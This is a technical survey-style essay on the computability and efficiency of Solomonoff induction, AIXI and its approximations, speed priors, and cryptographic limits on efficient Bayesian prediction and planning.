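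An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below, but a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts rise as the algorithm finds more programs. The estimated prediction converges, but it can rise and fall along the way. For example, if the estimates start at 0.02/0.04, the prediction is 0.5. If the algorithm then finds programs that print x0, the denominator may rise to 0.08, which lowers the prediction to 0.25. Finding more programs that print x1 can raise it again.

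In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof that no algorithm can approximate Solomonoff induction's predictions by lower bounds that converge to them. If one could, it would confirm in finite time that the probability of a 1 was above 1/2, whenever that was true. A program could then print ones until the algorithm confirmed that another 1 had a probability above 1/2, print a 0, and repeat. Each run of ones would end, because the sequence that continues with ones forever is computable and Solomonoff induction would learn to predict it. The program's output would also be computable, but Solomonoff induction would expect a 1 before each of its infinitely many zeros, which contradicts the theorem that it learns every computable sequence.

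Removing the programs that stop printing makes the prior harder to compute. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable, because removing these programs requires deciding which programs print forever. Rescaling M at each step instead keeps the predictions limit computable.

#### AIXI's extra difficulties

AIXI is not computable for any universal machine. Suppose AIXI followed some computable policy. As in Lattimore and Hutter's proof about computable policies, an environment μ could then run that policy and work against it. Here, μ gives a reward of 0 until the agent deviates from the policy and 1 forever afterward. By on-policy convergence, the value AIXI assigns to following the policy would approach zero. But μ never loses posterior weight, so AIXI would always assign a value of at least w(μ) to deviating. It would therefore eventually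 deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

Ties between actions create a further difficulty, because the estimated values of two equally good actions may keep changing order forever, even as the gap between them shrinks. An ε-optimal agent can avoid endless switching by keeping its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than, say, ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each further switch is a real improvement, so the agent switches only finitely often. Leike and Hutter note that ε can shrink over time at any computable rate without changing the result, so an ε-optimal agent loses little value.

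An infinite horizon causes problems because the universal mixture includes environments that stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the first action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the second gives a very small reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second. That definition also requires the agent to judge whether environments continue forever, which is why even ε-optimal versions are not limit computable for some universal machines. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later ends. Under it, ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine.

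For some universal machines, even approximating AIXI to within a small error is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine whose prior gives a large weight to an environment where the agent chooses between two actions. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. They prove that any agent whose value is always within 1/9 of the best possible must choose correctly for every program, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

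### What limit computability leaves out

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. A limit computable quantity has what they call an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to read its current guess. The guess will be close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough.

The user can't know how long to wait. If the waiting time had a computable bound, the user could wait that long and read off the answer, so the quantity would be computable after all. For the halting problem, the wait needed to be sure which n-bit programs halt grows faster than any computable function of n.

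Even a guess that has been stable for a long time can be badly wrong. Suppose the data are 50 ones. After a million steps, the algorithm has found a 30-bit program that prints ones forever, and it gives a probability of almost 1 that the next symbol is a 1. But a 20-bit program, which has 2^10 times as much weight, takes 10^15 steps to print 50 ones and then a 0. Nothing the algorithm computes in the first 10^14 steps reveals this. When it reaches the 20-bit program's output, the probability of another 1 drops to about 0.001, if no other program matters.

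Sterkenburg uses this problem to argue that the ideal is not within reach in any useful sense. A predictor has to give its answer before the next symbol arrives, so it needs a rule for when to stop calculating. If that rule is computable, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the rule is not computable, no machine can carry it out.

Comparing Solomonoff induction only with predictors at its own level of computability also does not give a class of methods that contains its own best member. The universal prior is computable from below and is the best such prior, up to a constant factor. But its predictions are only limit computable, and no limit computable predictor can learn every limit computable sequence. The proof is Putnam's, with a machine that can solve the halting problem in place of an ordinary computer. Sterkenburg notes that the argument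 repeats at every higher level of the hierarchy.

### Can the ideal still guide its approximations?

Solomonoff proposed in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for methods that computers can run. On this view, a theory can set a useful standard even if no machine fully meets it. Two philosophers have questioned whether Solomonoff's theory sets such a standard.

#### Neth's dilemma

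Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two standard replies to critics conflict. The first answers the objection that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and holds that different choices lead to the same predictions in the long run. The second is that computers can approximate the prior even though it is uncomputable. Neth argues that the replies conflict because computable approximations do not always come to make the same predictions.

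The reason is again Putnam's argument. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. Suppose one predictor gives all its weight to a fair coin, and another gives weight 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to "always 0". If the data are all zeros, the second predictor's probability that zeros will continue forever soon approaches 1, while the first predictor's stays at zero. The largest difference between their probabilities for any event therefore approaches 1, even though they see the same data. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which implies that such polarization is a general risk. If a prior p gives positive probability to an event to which another prior gives probability zero, then p also gives positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

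A defender of Solomonoff induction could say that the approximations are only tools for calculating, and that the agent's real beliefs are the Solomonoff prior. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since such an agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

A better answer is a narrower guarantee. Suppose both approximations give positive weight to every environment with a program of up to 100 bits that produces n symbols in at most n² steps. If the true environment is one of these, both sets of predictions merge with it, and so with each other. Neth anticipates this kind of answer and objects that it excludes some computable sequences in advance, which the Solomonoff prior was designed to avoid. The objection is correct, so any usable prior must assume more than computability. But the extra assumption can be much weaker than those of most statistical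 models, and the dilemma gives no reason to think that an approximation that makes it would predict badly.

#### Sterkenburg's objection

The usual way to approximate Solomonoff induction is to limit the number of steps each program may run. Sterkenburg points out that, for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which that predictor is the only program that matters within the limit. Every computable predictor therefore approximates some version of Solomonoff induction, so calling a predictor an approximation is uninformative.

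He also doubts that the ideal is a useful guide. No computable approximation learns every computable environment, which is the property that made the ideal attractive. The theory also doesn't show which approximations work better in the short run. In his view, the ideal supports little more than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers would do better to examine the assumptions built into their own methods.

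Fixing the universal machine before looking at any predictors answers the point about labels. Which environments a given predictor dominates, and with what weight, is then a substantive question. Sterkenburg would reply that any reason to choose one machine is a reason to prefer certain assumptions about the world, and he seems right. But his description of the advice omits that, by dominance, reducing a hypothesis's weight by a constant factor adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total log loss, while reducing it to zero can add an unlimited number. This helps in deciding what to cut, although it is true of every Bayesian mixture, not just the universal one.

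### Levin search

The simplest way to make these ideals computable is to run every program, but only for a limited time. Leonid Levin found an efficient way to divide the time for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search proceeds in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of length ℓ(p) up to i bits for

$$2^{\,i-\ell(p)}$$

steps, and checks the results. Each extra bit of length therefore halves a program's share of the time. If no valid program is the beginning of another, a whole phase takes at most 2^i steps.

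A program p that solves the problem in t steps finishes in the first phase i with i ≥ ℓ(p) + log t. The Kt complexity of an output is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that produce it. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes in phase 30, and the phases up to and including that one take about 2 billion steps in total. Apart from the time for checking, the search takes at most about 4 × 2^ℓ(p) times as long as p alone. This factor does not depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. But for a 100-bit program, the factor is about 5 × 10^30.

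Levin search cannot be used directly for prediction, because a prediction cannot be checked before the next symbol arrives. It also does not apply directly to an agent, which would need to check that a policy will earn a high reward.

### AIXItl

For agents, Hutter replaced the check with a proof. His algorithm AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, a program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn from now on. AIXItl runs every eligible program and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

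Without a further condition, a program that always output the highest possible rating for itself would win every time, however badly it acted. AIXItl therefore first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only programs with a proof that their ratings never exceed their true expected reward under AIXI's mixture. A program that does not finish within t steps gets a rating of zero for that cycle.

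Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these ratings, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. The guarantee excludes programs that act well but have no short proof. A chess program might win nearly all its games even though nobody can prove a useful lower bound on its expected reward. A program can also qualify by always rating itself zero, but AIXItl won't choose it over a program with a higher rating. Because the true expected reward is calculated under AIXI's mixture, a dogmatic prior would mislead AIXItl as well.

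AIXItl takes on the order of t·2^l steps per cycle, after an initial search that takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. Limiting programs to l = 100 bits, about 12 characters of ordinary text, still allows about 1.3 × 10^30 of them. If each runs for t = 1 million steps, one cycle takes about 10^36 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

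More computing power helps, but only slowly. A thousand times as much adds about 10 bits to l, and a million times as much adds about 20. *From AGI to ASI* similarly describes such schemes as improving with more computation but needing rapidly growing amounts of it.

### The speed prior

AIXItl excludes slow programs completely. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, instead gives them less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyzed it along with a variant of their own. Their variant divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

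$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Suppose that a 50-bit program takes 2^40 steps to print the data and a 70-bit program takes 2^10. The universal prior gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight. The variant gives the longer, faster program 1,024 times as much.

Schmidhuber's original prior comes from the phases of Levin search. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it equals

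$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

so it penalizes length twice as heavily. Both priors limit the total weight of data that are slow to compute. In the variant, all the histories that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. Also, if one program prints the data in f(n) steps, the contribution of programs that take much longer than f(n) vanishes as n grows.

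#### How well speed priors predict

If a program p prints n symbols of the true sequence in t(n) steps, the variant's total log loss on them is at most ℓ(p) + log t(n) bits. For a 100-bit program that takes n³ steps, this bound is about 160 bits after a million symbols, compared with 100 for the universal prior. Since each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, the predictor makes at most 160 mistakes. The bound grows by only about 10 bits each time the sequence becomes ten times as long.

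Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random sources whose probabilities an algorithm can compute in polynomial time, at least to within a constant factor. If a predictor that knows the source makes E errors in expectation over n symbols, the variant makes at most

$$2D_n+2\sqrt{E\,D_n}$$

more, where D_n grows only in proportion to log n. Even if E is close to n, the number of extra errors per symbol goes to zero.

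For Schmidhuber's prior, they prove a logarithmic error bound only for deterministic sequences. Whether it also predicts random sources well is an open question. A typical record of n coin flips has no program much shorter than n bits. Because Schmidhuber's prior doubles the penalty on length, it gives such a record a probability of about 2^−2n or less, while the true probability is 2^−n. The prior therefore does not dominate the fair-coin distribution, and the usual proof fails.

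#### How long they take to compute

| | Filan and colleagues' variant | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | Of order log n | Of order log n |
| Random sources computable in polynomial time | Extra errors of order √(n log n) at most | Open |
| Time to compute for any history | At most doubly exponential | At most exponential |
| Time along a sequence computable in polynomial time | At most exponential | Polynomial |

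The two priors require different amounts of computation because they weight long programs differently. There are up to 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ, and the variant gives each a weight of up to 2^−ℓ, so long programs can matter together even though each has little weight. An algorithm may have to run a huge number of them. The other prior's doubled penalty makes long programs negligible as a group, so the algorithm can stop much earlier.

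The running time of Schmidhuber's prior is polynomial, but its constant factor is impractically large. To get an accurate value, Levin search has to continue until the remaining phases would add little compared with the probability it has already found. If a program p of length ℓ(p) bits prints the data in t steps, the search takes on the order of 2^(2ℓ(p))·t steps, so the constant is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program.

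Putnam's construction shows that neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all histories. If a polynomial-time algorithm could compute the predictions, another could compute the sequence that always contradicts them. Both priors make only about log n errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time, but they would make an error at every step of this one. The same argument rules out any polynomial-time predictor that learns every sequence computable in polynomial time. It does not rule out a polynomial-time predictor for all environments that run within one fixed limit, such as n² steps, because the predictor may take longer than that, and computing the sequence that contradicts it may then also exceed the limit.

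## Can an efficient algorithm match a Bayesian predictor over efficient environments?

If secure cryptography is possible, no efficient algorithm can match a Bayesian predictor over all efficient environments. Putnam's argument does not establish this when the predictor may run for longer than the environments in its prior, say n⁵ steps when they take at most n², because the true environment can then be computable, efficient and in the prior. *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* derives a weaker Solomonoff-style error bound for a bounded, computable form of induction over programs, so such limits do not rule out error bounds. Finding the right environment is difficult because the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of their programs.

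### A generator with a 128-bit key

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random key into a long sequence. It is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from coin flips. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit key into a million bits. Each of the 2^128 keys defines a deterministic environment that takes little compute to run. A predictor that has the generator but not the key can give each of these environments a prior weight of 2^−128.

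The exact Bayesian mixture loses at most 128 bits in total, by dominance. It predicts the first symbols only about as well as chance, but each one rules out about half of the remaining keys. After 150 symbols, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in 4 million, and from then on the mixture predicts with near certainty.

An efficient predictor can't match the exact Bayesian on the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. Suppose one saved 20 bits over a million symbols compared with always predicting 1/2, so that it lost 999,980 bits. Its probabilities for all sequences of that length add up to 1, so at most one coin-flip sequence in 2^20 could give it such a low loss. Adding up its losses would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, with about one false alarm in a million. This test takes hardly longer to run than the predictor, so it can't work if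 the generator is secure. Every efficient predictor therefore loses about one bit per symbol for a typical key, or about a million bits in total, compared with 128 for the exact Bayesian.

A 20-bit key allows only about a million candidate sequences, so a predictor can generate them all and match the Bayesian predictor exactly. With a 128-bit key, a computer testing 10^18 keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Formally, any fixed key length only multiplies the running time by a constant, so cryptographers let the key grow and require security against every algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the key's length.

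The predictor fails under almost every key, so averaging over this prior doesn't help it. But if the generator's code is 1,000 bits long, a universal prior gives the whole family a weight of only about 2^−1000, so the million lost bits add almost nothing to the average divergence.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but they exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given a typical output, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, list candidates based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, and note that a quantum computer could break many of the classic ones. A proof that one-way functions exist would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

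### Sampling is easy and conditioning is hard

The example can also be described as a single environment that picks a 128-bit key at random and then runs the generator, so it is easy to sample from. Predicting symbol 1,001 is much harder, because the prediction depends on how the samples that begin with the observed 1,000 symbols continue, and only about one sample in 2^128 begins that way.

The same is true of the prior as a whole. Running the universal machine behind the universal prior for only t steps draws a sample from the time-bounded universal distribution, so sampling takes about t steps. But conditioning this distribution on an observed history amounts to Bayesian prediction with a prior over all environments within the time limit.

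In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin considered an algorithm that could do such conditioning for every efficient process. Given a polynomial-time randomized program and the beginning of its output, the algorithm must draw a random continuation with approximately the right probabilities. They called this universal extrapolation and showed that it is feasible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Hirahara and Nanashima note in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* that the 1990 paper gave the high-level ideas but no formal statements.

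One direction follows from the example, since an extrapolator would break the generator by predicting its output. For the other direction, the process defines a function from its random tape to its output. If no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can find a tape that would have produced the history. Running the process on that tape then yields a continuation.

The inverter has to choose nearly uniformly at random among all the tapes that fit. If nine out of ten fitting tapes continue with a 1, an inverter that always found the tenth would wrongly predict a 0. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, describe universal extrapolation as reverse sampling of this kind. They also cite a 1992 result by Impagliazzo that gives the same equivalence for estimating the probability of a given output, which is relevant because a prediction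 is a ratio of two such probabilities.

### Average-case and worst-case hardness

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t(x) is mildly hard on average to compute, where K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps and t is polynomial in the length of x. Mildly hard on average means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings.

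Even a small improvement on a trivial guess would violate this condition. The trivial guess is that K^t(x) equals the length of x, which is nearly always close because most strings do not compress. For strings of a million bits, it is off by more than about 20 bits for only about one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that any efficient algorithm that beats this guess even slightly could break one-way functions.

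The one-way function built from the hardness of K^t takes as input a length ℓ and a program of that length, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints within t steps. Inverting it on (ℓ, x) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints x within t steps, so trying each ℓ in increasing order until the inversion succeeds gives K^t(x).

The opposite direction uses the fact that a generator's output has a short description, consisting of the key and the generator's code, while coin flips usually have none. An algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string would therefore break the generator, but one that is right only for most strings might not. The generator in the example has at most 2^128 possible outputs among 2^1,000,000 strings, so the algorithm could be wrong on all of them and still be right on almost all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by using generators that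 lengthen the key only slightly and preserve nearly all of its randomness. The outputs of these generators make up a large enough fraction of all strings that a usually correct algorithm has to be right on many of them.

Average-case algorithms also differ in whether they may give wrong answers. An errorless algorithm may give up on a few inputs but is never wrong. Liu and Pass illustrate the difference with random logical formulas that have 1,000 constraints per variable. Almost none of these formulas has a solution, so an algorithm that always answers "no solution" is nearly always right. No one knows whether an efficient errorless algorithm exists for them.

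#### Inference in Bayesian networks

Hardness results for Bayesian networks concern the worst case. A Bayesian network represents a joint distribution by giving each variable a table of probabilities that depend on a few earlier variables. Sampling is easy because it only requires drawing each variable in order from its table.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, by turning logical formulas into networks. For a formula with 100 variables, the network starts with 100 fair coins, one for each variable. Further nodes check the formula's constraints, and a last node is true if all of them hold. The probability that this last node is true is positive if the formula has a solution and zero otherwise, so computing it exactly would solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

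In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximation can be just as hard. Suppose an algorithm could estimate any conditional probability with an error below 1/2. We could use it to estimate the probability that the first coin is 1, given that the last variable is true. If the formula has a solution, an estimate above 1/2 means the true probability is positive, so some solution has a 1 there. Any other estimate means the true probability is below 1, so some solution has a 0 there. We then fix that value and repeat the process for the next coin. After 100 estimates, the values form a solution if there is one, and we can check them by substituting them into the formula.

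These results assume only that P ≠ NP (or a close variant for randomized algorithms), which is weaker than assuming that one-way functions exist. But they concern only the worst-case networks, and exact inference is fast in tree-shaped networks. The pseudorandom generator is a stronger obstacle to prediction because efficient algorithms fail to predict its output for almost every key.

### Five learning paradises

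The survey by Goldberg and colleagues compares five abilities that an efficient learner might have. They call each a "learning paradise" because even the weakest is far beyond current theory and practice. The circuits in the table are polynomial-size networks of logic gates, and a source is "efficient" if a program can sample from it in polynomial time.

| Paradise | What the learner receives | What it must produce |
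|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The beginning of a sequence from an unknown efficient source | Nearly correct probabilities for the next block, at most positions |
| Distribution learning | Independent samples from an unknown efficient source | A program that generates samples with nearly the same distribution |
| Agnostic learning | Labeled inputs, where the labels may be noisy | A rule almost as accurate as the best circuit |
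| PAC learning | Inputs labeled by an unknown circuit, and labels for any inputs it asks about | A rule that is right on nearly all new inputs |
| Heuristic learning | Inputs labeled by a circuit that an efficient procedure picked at random | Guesses slightly better than chance, on average over circuits |

Each paradise implies the next. Extrapolation implies distribution learning because independent samples, placed one after another, form a sequence whose next block has exactly the source's distribution. An extrapolator given such a sequence can therefore generate new samples.

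The step to agnostic learning again involves conditioning, because distribution learning yields a program that generates inputs together with their labels, while a classifier must output the label of a given input. Goldberg and colleagues show that distribution learning would itself break one-way functions, which makes the conditioning feasible. PAC learning is the special case of agnostic learning without noise. The last step also relies on cryptography, because a heuristic learner cannot query the labels of inputs it chooses.

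Secure cryptography rules out heuristic learning, and therefore all five. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from a one-way function. It uses a secret key to assign labels that look random to any efficient test. Suppose an efficient learner saw some of these labels and then guessed 51 percent of new ones correctly. If the labels were truly random, the chance of scoring that high on 100,000 new inputs would be less than one in a billion. The learner could therefore be used to tell the function's labels from truly random ones, which no efficient test can do if the cryptography is secure.

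In the other direction, all five paradises would follow if every NP problem were easy on typical inputs. Heuristica is Impagliazzo's name for a world where this is true but P ≠ NP. He called a world where some NP problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions don't exist Pessiland, because it would have neither fast algorithms for those problems nor secure cryptography. Goldberg and colleagues place the paradises between these two worlds, but nobody has worked out exactly which complexity assumption each one corresponds to.

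### Solomonoff induction with a time limit

Extrapolation, the strongest of the five, is a time-bounded version of Solomonoff induction. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that extrapolation is possible if an efficient algorithm can estimate compressibility. Specifically, they assume that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm, given any n-bit string x and time limit t, returns with high probability a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n).

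This is a worst-case assumption, since the estimate has to be good for every string. The assumption would hold if NP were easy on average, but it also rules out one-way functions, so anyone who trusts modern cryptography should expect it to be false. The theorem still shows that if the assumption held, nothing else would prevent efficient Solomonoff induction.

The result is weaker if we assume only that one-way functions do not exist. An algorithm could then condition the time-bounded universal distribution on all but a fraction δ of its histories, in time polynomial in 1/δ. This is again only an average guarantee, so the algorithm may fail in rare environments. To cover an environment with a 1,000-bit program, δ might have to be below 2^−1000, so the running time could be polynomial in 2^1000.

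#### Computational depth

Hirahara and Nanashima measure the difficulty of conditioning by computational depth, which is the length of a string's shortest fast description minus the length of its shortest description with no time limit. Suppose the shortest program that prints a 1,000-bit string is 50 bits long but takes 2^200 steps, and the shortest fast program that prints it is 1,000 bits long. The string then has a depth of 950 bits.

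Earlier work showed how to condition the universal distribution on a history in time exponential in the history's depth, if (slightly generalized) one-way functions do not exist. The output of an efficient random source with an s-bit program usually has a depth of at most about s. For some sources the depth is of order s, so conditioning on the whole history this way can take about 2^s steps.

#### Advice and context

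To avoid this problem, Hirahara and Nanashima divide the history into blocks. Programs can read all the earlier blocks as advice, which doesn't count toward their length. Only the beginning of the current block serves as context, which a program has to reproduce before its next output counts as a prediction. For example, if a source keeps repeating a 1,000-bit pattern, a description of the first block has to spell out the pattern, but a very short program can copy it from the advice in every later block.

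Suppose s = 1,000 and the time limit t is about a million steps, so log t is about 20. Let the predictor's probabilities be within ε = 0.1 of the truth at all but a fraction δ = 0.1 of positions. Ignoring constant factors, the method needs about 50 blocks of 20,000 symbols.

Under the assumption, the depths of the blocks, each measured relative to the earlier ones, add up to at most about

$$s+b\log t=1{,}000+50\times 20=2{,}000$$

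where b is the number of blocks. The average depth is therefore 40, and conditioning at that depth takes about 2^40 steps instead of 2^1000. However, an average of 40 guarantees only that the depth is at most 400 in nine blocks out of ten. For this reason the running time of the simple version grows like t to the power 1/δ, which is polynomial in t only if δ is fixed.

The same sum bounds the prediction error, so the divergence from the true source averages at most about 40 bits per block, or 0.002 bits per symbol. The predictor needs the context to learn how the current block relates to the past. If every block were a single symbol, the log t bits of overhead would apply to every symbol, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

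#### How much data it needs

The simple version needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) symbols, about a million in the example, and must be given the sequence's length in advance. Solomonoff induction without a time limit needs about as many. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that every predictor, however slow, needs at least about s/ε² + s/δ symbols, which is 110,000 in the example.

A second version runs in time polynomial in t even when δ shrinks, but its bound on the data is much larger. Up to logarithmic factors it is

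$$\frac{s\,n^2}{\varepsilon^{6}\,\delta^{5}}$$

where n is now the number of bits per symbol. With one-bit symbols, this is about 10^14 in the example. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether an equally fast predictor can reach the smaller bound.

### Matching other efficient predictors

Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of polynomial-time predictors that does not depend on the source of the data. They prove, without any assumption, that if an efficient algorithm can predict the next bits of a source to any fixed accuracy, some member of the family can too. In the example with the 128-bit key, no efficient algorithm beats coin flips, so the guarantee doesn't require these predictors to beat them.

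The sources that efficient algorithms can predict are those that an efficient program can compress block by block. This compression divides the sequence into blocks of constant length and describes each block with a fast program that can read the earlier ones. A source is efficiently predictable if, for every ε > 0, there is a block length for which the average total length of these descriptions exceeds the source's entropy by at most ε bits per symbol.

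The guarantee covers only predictions of the next bit or a short block, and only constant levels of accuracy, such as being within 0.1 of the truth at 90 percent of positions. The theorem also doesn't specify which member of the family suits a given source. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that their algorithm may be too slow for practical use.

### Learning labels for unpredictable data

A learner may learn to label inputs that it cannot predict, such as those produced by a secure generator. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives one input at a time, guesses its label, 0 or 1, and then sees the true label. The inputs can depend on each other in any way, but the labels come from a fixed function that does not change in response to the learner or the inputs.

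Whether an efficient algorithm can match a Bayesian predictor depends on the VC dimension of the class of possible labeling functions, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold function assigns 1 to every number above some point and 0 to every other number. The class of threshold functions has VC dimension 1, because no threshold function assigns 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. A learner can learn a class from independent inputs exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. If an adversary chooses the inputs, even thresholds are unlearnable, because the adversary can always pick the next input from the range where the learner is still uncertain.

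Voitovych and colleagues show that efficient processes harm a learner much less than adversaries do. For any class of VC dimension d, a single algorithm learns the labels under every process that a program can sample within a given polynomial time limit. Over T inputs, its regret grows more slowly than T, so the number of mistakes per input goes to zero. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in T^d and the time limit, and it needs a subroutine that finds a function in the class that fits given labeled examples.

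Before it starts, the algorithm draws N complete input sequences from a universal distribution like the one described earlier. It never has to condition this simulator on the inputs it has seen, and so avoids the step that cryptography makes hard. Up to a constant factor, its expected regret is at most

$$d\log T+\frac{dT}{N}+d\,D+\frac{D\,T}{\log(1+N/T)}$$

where D is the KL divergence of the simulator from the true process. D depends on the length of the shortest efficient program for that process.

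The last term makes the guarantee very weak in practice. If D is 100 bits and the algorithm draws N = T² sequences, this term is about 100T/log T. For a million inputs it is about 5 million, though the learner can make at most a million mistakes. It falls below T only when T exceeds 2^100, or about 10^30. Voitovych and colleagues prove that the trade-off between the number of samples and the simulator's accuracy is essentially unavoidable.

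They also prove that if the true labeling function may lie outside the class, no algorithm that only draws samples from the simulator can guarantee sublinear regret relative to the best function in the class. This holds even when the simulator is perfect and the VC dimension is 1.

Both limits disappear if the simulator can continue any given history. The regret is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{d\,T\,(1+D)}$$

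and the algorithm runs in polynomial time, given a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function in the class. The true labeling function can be outside the class. With d = 10, D = 100 and a million inputs, the bound is about 32,000 extra mistakes, or 3.2 percent. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can condition the universal simulator in this way, so the result applies only to more restricted families of processes.

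### Are natural environments cryptographic?

A common objection is that results based on cryptography have little bearing on prediction in practice, because natural data such as weather and bird song do not contain hidden 128-bit keys. Goldberg and colleagues agree that these results are compatible with the success of machine learning. The paradises require guarantees for every efficient source or every small circuit, whereas practical methods exploit regularities in natural data. Nobody has shown that these methods can break standard cryptography.

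Some real data contains encrypted text, but the added loss is usually small. Suppose 1 percent of a stream is encrypted and an efficient predictor treats that part as coin flips. It loses about 0.01 bits per symbol more than an exact Bayesian predictor that could recover the keys. It can still predict the other 99 percent well, and an efficient competitor could not decrypt the encrypted part either.

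The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect practical predictors to fail everywhere. But it is not a guarantee, because "not cryptographic" does not define a class of environments. Proving that a predictor matches a Bayesian one requires a specific class that is easy to condition on, and some reason to believe that the true environment is in it.

Classes that look simple can also be hard to learn. A halfspace is a rule that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Goldberg and colleagues explain that halfspaces can be learned efficiently with linear programming if some halfspace fits all the labels. Amit Daniely showed in 2016, under an assumption about random systems of equations, that when the labels are noisy, it is hard to learn to do even slightly better than chance, although some halfspace predicts nearly all the labels correctly.

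Efficient algorithms do exist for other classes. For a coin of unknown bias, Laplace's rule computes the exact Bayesian prediction from the numbers of heads and tails so far. Voitovych and colleagues obtain their stronger guarantee for linear dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state plus Gaussian noise. The matrix can be unknown, as long as its entries are bounded and it does not make the state grow exponentially. The guarantee holds even when past states affect the system for a very long time, a case earlier methods could not handle. Voitovych and colleagues prove a similar result for Glauber dynamics, a model from statistical physics in which variables change one at a time in response to their neighbors.

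In supervised learning, Marco Carmosino and colleagues found in 2016 an algorithm that learns constant-depth circuits that can also count modulo a prime number. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial, but it must be able to request the label of any input it chooses. It is still unknown whether random examples would be enough, even for an algorithm that runs in subexponential time.

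## Is acting computationally harder than predicting?

Acting is harder than predicting in general. Even if predictions required no computation, an agent would still have to choose a plan, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. Efficient planning is possible in some environments, mainly those where the agent can observe enough of the current state. Some newer agents have no planner, but they need predictions that are harder to compute.

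### The size of the tree

With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of possible histories by 64. At a horizon of 10, expectimax has to evaluate 64^10 branches, or about 10^18. At a billion branches per second, choosing a single action would take about 37 years. A horizon of 20 has about 10^36 branches.

The calculation is much shorter in a Markov decision process whose state the agent can see. All histories that lead to the same state at the same step have the same future, so the agent needs only one value for each state and step. If there are at most K states, K actions and K steps, computing these values takes on the order of K^4 operations, or 100 million for K = 100 (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*).

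### Planning with a hidden state

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only a noisy signal of the state. If the agent knows the environment's rules, prediction is still easy. It keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, which takes about S² multiplications per step for S states. Planning is hard because the best action can depend on the entire history.

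A Bayesian mixture has a hidden state even when its candidate environments do not, because the agent does not know which candidate is true. Suppose a logical formula has 100 variables and 1,000 constraints. Each constraint specifies values for three of the variables and holds if at least one of them has its specified value. Each constraint has one candidate environment, with prior weight 1/1000. In every candidate, the agent sets the 100 variables one by one, sees nothing in between, and at the end gets a reward of 1 if that candidate's constraint holds.

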